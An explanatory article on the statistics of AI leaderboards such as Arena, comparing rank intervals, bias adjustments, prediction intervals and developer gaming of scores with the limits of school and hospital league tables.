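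Collecting more votes does not remove this fragility. Suppose A beats B in 5,050 of 10,000 direct votes. The lead is well within the range of chance, and deleting 101 of A's wins, about 1% of the votes, reverses it. With a million votes and the same win rate, A's lead is ten standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance, but deleting 10,001 of its wins, again about 1% of the votes, still reverses it. Confidence intervals also assume that the votes are independent draws from one population. Huang and colleagues point out that the same person may vote many times, so the votes may contain less information than the same number of independent votes would.

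A 50.5% win rate is a very small advantage, however certain it is. For such cases, Neuhof and Benjamini count only leads above a set margin, called an indifference margin. They showed the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using results for 15 models on 100 questions per subject, each asked in 100 different wordings. With 570,000 answers per model, the statistical tests separated all the models, so each rank interval contained a single rank. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a lead of more than two percentage points of accuracy, the intervals overlapped again.

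One might decide that a difference on Arena matters only if a model wins more than 52% of votes against a rival, which corresponds to a lead of more than 14 points. To pass an uncorrected test, a model's lead must then exceed 14 points by more than the margin of error in the gap. Only 6 of the 45 pairs in the November top ten pass, compared with 27 when any difference counts. The six pairs are Carbon and Argon each against the models in eighth, ninth and tenth place.

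The right margin depends on what the reader would give up for a better model. On its page of 22 November, Arena recommended Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro for "near-frontier performance" at a tenth of the price. It was 46 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, so Gemini should win about 57% of votes between them. Someone who pays for thousands of answers a day might reasonably ignore that gap, even though it is statistically clear.

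## What a rank interval leaves out

A rank interval accounts only for chance. It can be narrow and correctly calculated even when the comparison is unfair, the test has little to do with what the reader needs, or somebody has manipulated the figures. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter raised all these problems for schools and hospitals, and AI leaderboards have them too, though not always in the same form.

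### Unfair comparison

A school that admits able pupils will usually get good examination results, even if its teaching is ordinary. Murray Aitkin and Nicholas Longford found in 1986 that verbal reasoning scores at age 11 correlated at about 0.7 with examination results at 16. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter therefore thought a fair comparison needed at least some adjustment for pupils' earlier attainment.

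Goldstein and Thomas's study of 325 schools and colleges shows roughly how much this matters. For students whose results in the GCSE, the exam taken at 16, were in the middle half, the correlation between an institution's raw average and its adjusted result was only 0.59. If both sets of results follow bell curves, about 30% of the institutions in the top half of the raw table would fall in the bottom half of the adjusted one. Collecting more data would not reveal the problem, because it would narrow the interval around a raw average and make a school with a favourable intake look more certain to be good.

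The adjusted comparison still left most pairs of schools indistinguishable, and it was also incomplete. Other research by Goldstein had shown that results at 16 depend on a pupil's primary school as well as their score at 11, and nobody had seriously tried to correct for errors in the test scores.

Most AI benchmarks avoid the problem of intake by putting the same questions to every model. On Arena, too, both models in a battle answer the same question, but the circumstances of the vote can still favour one of them. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

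When Arena started to count these votes in May, it added two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With model A on the left, the gap in effect becomes

gap = score of A − score of B + p ± q,

where p is the advantage of the left-hand position and q is the advantage of coming from the same company. The sign of q is plus if only A has this advantage and minus if only B has it. The computer estimates p and q from the votes, together with the scores. If the left-hand model won 52% of the votes between equally good models, for example, p would be about 14 points, and neither model's score would benefit.

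The position bias would largely cancel out anyway if each model appeared on the left half the time, but the company bias would not, because a company whose models are popular for ordinary chats would have the advantage in more battles than its rivals. This is Arena's closest equivalent to a school with a favourable intake. Using a single value of q also treats the advantage as equally large for every company, so some bias may remain.

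Arena makes a further correction, called style control, because voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type. It adds terms for differences in length and format to the same formula, so that a model's score reflects how it would do against answers similar in both. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects in web search than in ordinary chat, and it removed style control from the search leaderboard while it studied those effects. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that also accounts for the factual accuracy of answers.

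Adjusting a model's score for style differs from adjusting a school's results for its pupils' earlier attainment, because pupils arrive with that attainment, while a model produces the length and format of its own answers. Removing the effect of style therefore means deciding what should count as a good answer, and someone who finds well-organized answers more useful has reason to prefer the uncorrected score.

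### The choice of what to measure

School tables involve similar decisions. On the A-level scale, a student with three B grades scores higher than a student with two A grades by total points (24 to 20) but lower by average (8 to 10). Goldstein and Spiegelhalter pointed out that the government's analysis gave different results for schools depending on which measure it used, and that models based on either measure may fit the data equally well.

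Arena changed its measures for AI agents three times in the autumn of 2026. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. One of Arena's scores for agents, Steerability, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. Suppose in 100 turns model A makes ten mistakes and fixes nine when corrected, while model B makes two and fixes one. A would score 90% and B 50%, although B's user had far less to correct. On 30 September Arena began counting every turn it could judge, so that a model gets credit for being right the first time.

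Twelve days later Arena replaced its score for recovering from failed commands. The old score left out sessions where nothing went wrong, and its simple rules counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. The new score uses an AI judge to identify failures and counts them per command. Many models shifted as a result. On 18 November Arena again announced updated definitions, along with a new Agent Arena Index. More sessions would have made the old scores more precise but would not have fixed any of their defects.

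### Ranks on new tasks

Parents want to know how a school will do in future, but a league table describes pupils who entered the school years ago. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter put the gap between those pupils and the next entrants at three years or more for A-levels and six for GCSEs. In *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice* (2009), George Leckie and Goldstein included the uncertainty of predicting that far ahead and could distinguish only a handful of schools from the average or from one another.

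A fixed version of an AI model does not change in this way, but people use it for tasks that no benchmark contains. To examine this, Neuhof and Benjamini compared the models in their MMLU data several times. The average gap between any two models was the same each time, but its standard error depended on what they treated as the sample.

Suppose one model leads another by two percentage points. The standard error of the lead across 570,000 separate answers might be 0.08 points, which would put the lead beyond doubt. But if the lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, its standard error across 57 subjects is 10/√57, or 1.3 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Someone who plans to use the models on new subjects needs the second calculation, because the first applies only to the exact questions in the test.

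In the real data, the ranks that looked certain when Neuhof and Benjamini counted each answer separately looked just as certain when they treated the 100 wordings of each question as the sample. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The smaller sample does not explain the overlap, because the ranks stayed clear with only 57 wordings. The models hardly differed in virology, and 27 of the subjects gave little or no help in telling them apart. Since nobody drew the MMLU subjects at random, even the wider intervals are reliable only for new subjects that resemble those already in the test.

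These intervals still describe a model's average performance over many subjects. A user with one new task needs a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the model's rank on that task with a stated probability. Neuhof and Benjamini built one from 47 of the subjects:

1. For each subject, they calculated the model's 95% rank interval, which gives a best and a worst possible rank.
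2. They sorted the 47 best ranks, starting from the top of the table, and took the 12th.
3. They sorted the 47 worst ranks in the same way and took the 36th.

If a new subject comes from the same population, its best rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 48. The chance that it falls above the 12th is therefore at most 12/48, or 25%. The chance that its worst rank falls below the 36th is also at most 25%. The new subject's own rank interval has a further 5% risk of being wrong. These risks add up to at most 55%, so the prediction interval contains the model's true rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time.

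That is a weak guarantee. With 47 subjects, a 95% interval would have to run at least from the best rank the model could hold in any subject to the worst. On the ten subjects that Neuhof and Benjamini held back, the intervals met the 45% guarantee, but most models' ranks varied a good deal from subject to subject, with the exception of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an older model from Meta. Asking more questions in each subject narrows a confidence interval, but a prediction interval stays wide if a model really is better at some subjects than at others.

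### The same votes from different users

Users can also want different things from the same task. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues imagine six models, a to f, and two populations of users. In the first, 60% rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the second, users fall into ten equal groups, each with a different ranking, and every user's favourite is a, b or c.

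In both electorates, each model wins 60% of votes against every model that comes later in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry ranking is therefore the same in both, and with enough votes every rank interval would contain a single rank. Users in the second electorate who try the top three models will find their favourite among them, but for 40% of users in the first electorate, those are the three models they like least.

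Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. For a list of the top k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer some model outside the list to every model on it. They tested the rule on simulated users whose tastes followed the rankings in 20 categories of Arena questions. The Bradley–Terry top four and top five broke the rule when users' tastes stayed close to their category's ranking, but no list broke it when tastes varied widely within each category. The problem can therefore occur with rankings like Arena's, but a simulation cannot show how many real users it affects.

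Goldstein and Spiegelhalter gave a similar example in which one school does better with weak pupils and another with strong ones. A school table can deal with this by giving separate results for pupils with different earlier scores. Arena's separate rankings for fields such as law and medicine help in the same way when people's needs depend on their field, but not when two people ask the same question and want different kinds of answer.

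### Manipulation

New York adjusted surgeons' death rates for their patients' recorded risks, so recording more risks lowered a surgeon's adjusted rate. Recorded congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% of patients in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991, with the state's programme under way. The surgeon in tenth place of the 17 had an actual death rate of 3.01%, an expected rate of 2.95% and an adjusted rate of 3.05%. If extra recorded risks had raised the expected rate to 4%, the adjusted rate would have dropped to 2.25% and the surgeon would have moved up to seventh place with the same eight deaths.

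More careful record-keeping may explain part of the rise in heart failure. But Goldstein and Spiegelhalter listed other ways hospitals could improve their figures, such as turning away certain patients. Californian hospitals reportedly sent some patients home early so that deaths soon after discharge would not count against the hospitals.

Voters on Arena can cheat too, for example by getting a model to reveal its name and then voting for it. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter that removes conversations in which users try to identify the models. These conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes. Two months later Arena began to exclude people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

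AI developers, unlike schools, can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores gives a result that is too high on average. Suppose that a developer enters identical copies of a model whose true score is 1500, and that each copy's score has a standard error of 5 points, about the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's. A single copy is as likely to score too low as too high. With two copies, the better score is too low only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time. With more copies, the bias grows:

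| Copies tested | Best score, on average | How often its 95% interval misses 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500 | 5% |
| 10 | 1508 | 22% |
| 27 | 1510 | 50% |
| 50 | 1511 | 72% |

Third and eighth place were ten points apart in Arena's table of 18 November 2026. If a developer discarded some copies of a model, the published interval would still look normal, because it doesn't account for them.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but such noise is enough for a developer to gain by picking the higher score.

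The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the table above.

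When the versions really differ, choosing the one with the best score can produce a large gain, but most of that gain is real. If the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 5, the best observed score is on average 32 points above the mean of all versions. About 30 of those points are real and 2 are luck. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. But the developer finds the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best for other purposes.

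Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. Among the 45 models in the Arena votes that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed, the experimental version came 7th, with a rank interval from 2 to 8, and the public version came 38th, with an interval from 35 to 40. Both intervals were sound, but anyone who used the experimental version's interval to judge the public version would have been badly misled.

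Developers can also train their models on questions from Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still suggests that developers can train a model for a particular test, much as schools drill pupils on past exam papers.

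Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private result and limit how many versions each developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena did neither, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. But since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after the model's release.

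New votes reduce the bias because the developer did not select the model based on them. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release, about half the lucky gain remains after 3,000 new votes, and a tenth remains after 27,000. New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from choosing or training a model to suit Arena's voters. Arena also lets developers show a score at launch, shortly before the model's full public release. Developers who do this must confirm in writing that the scored and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.
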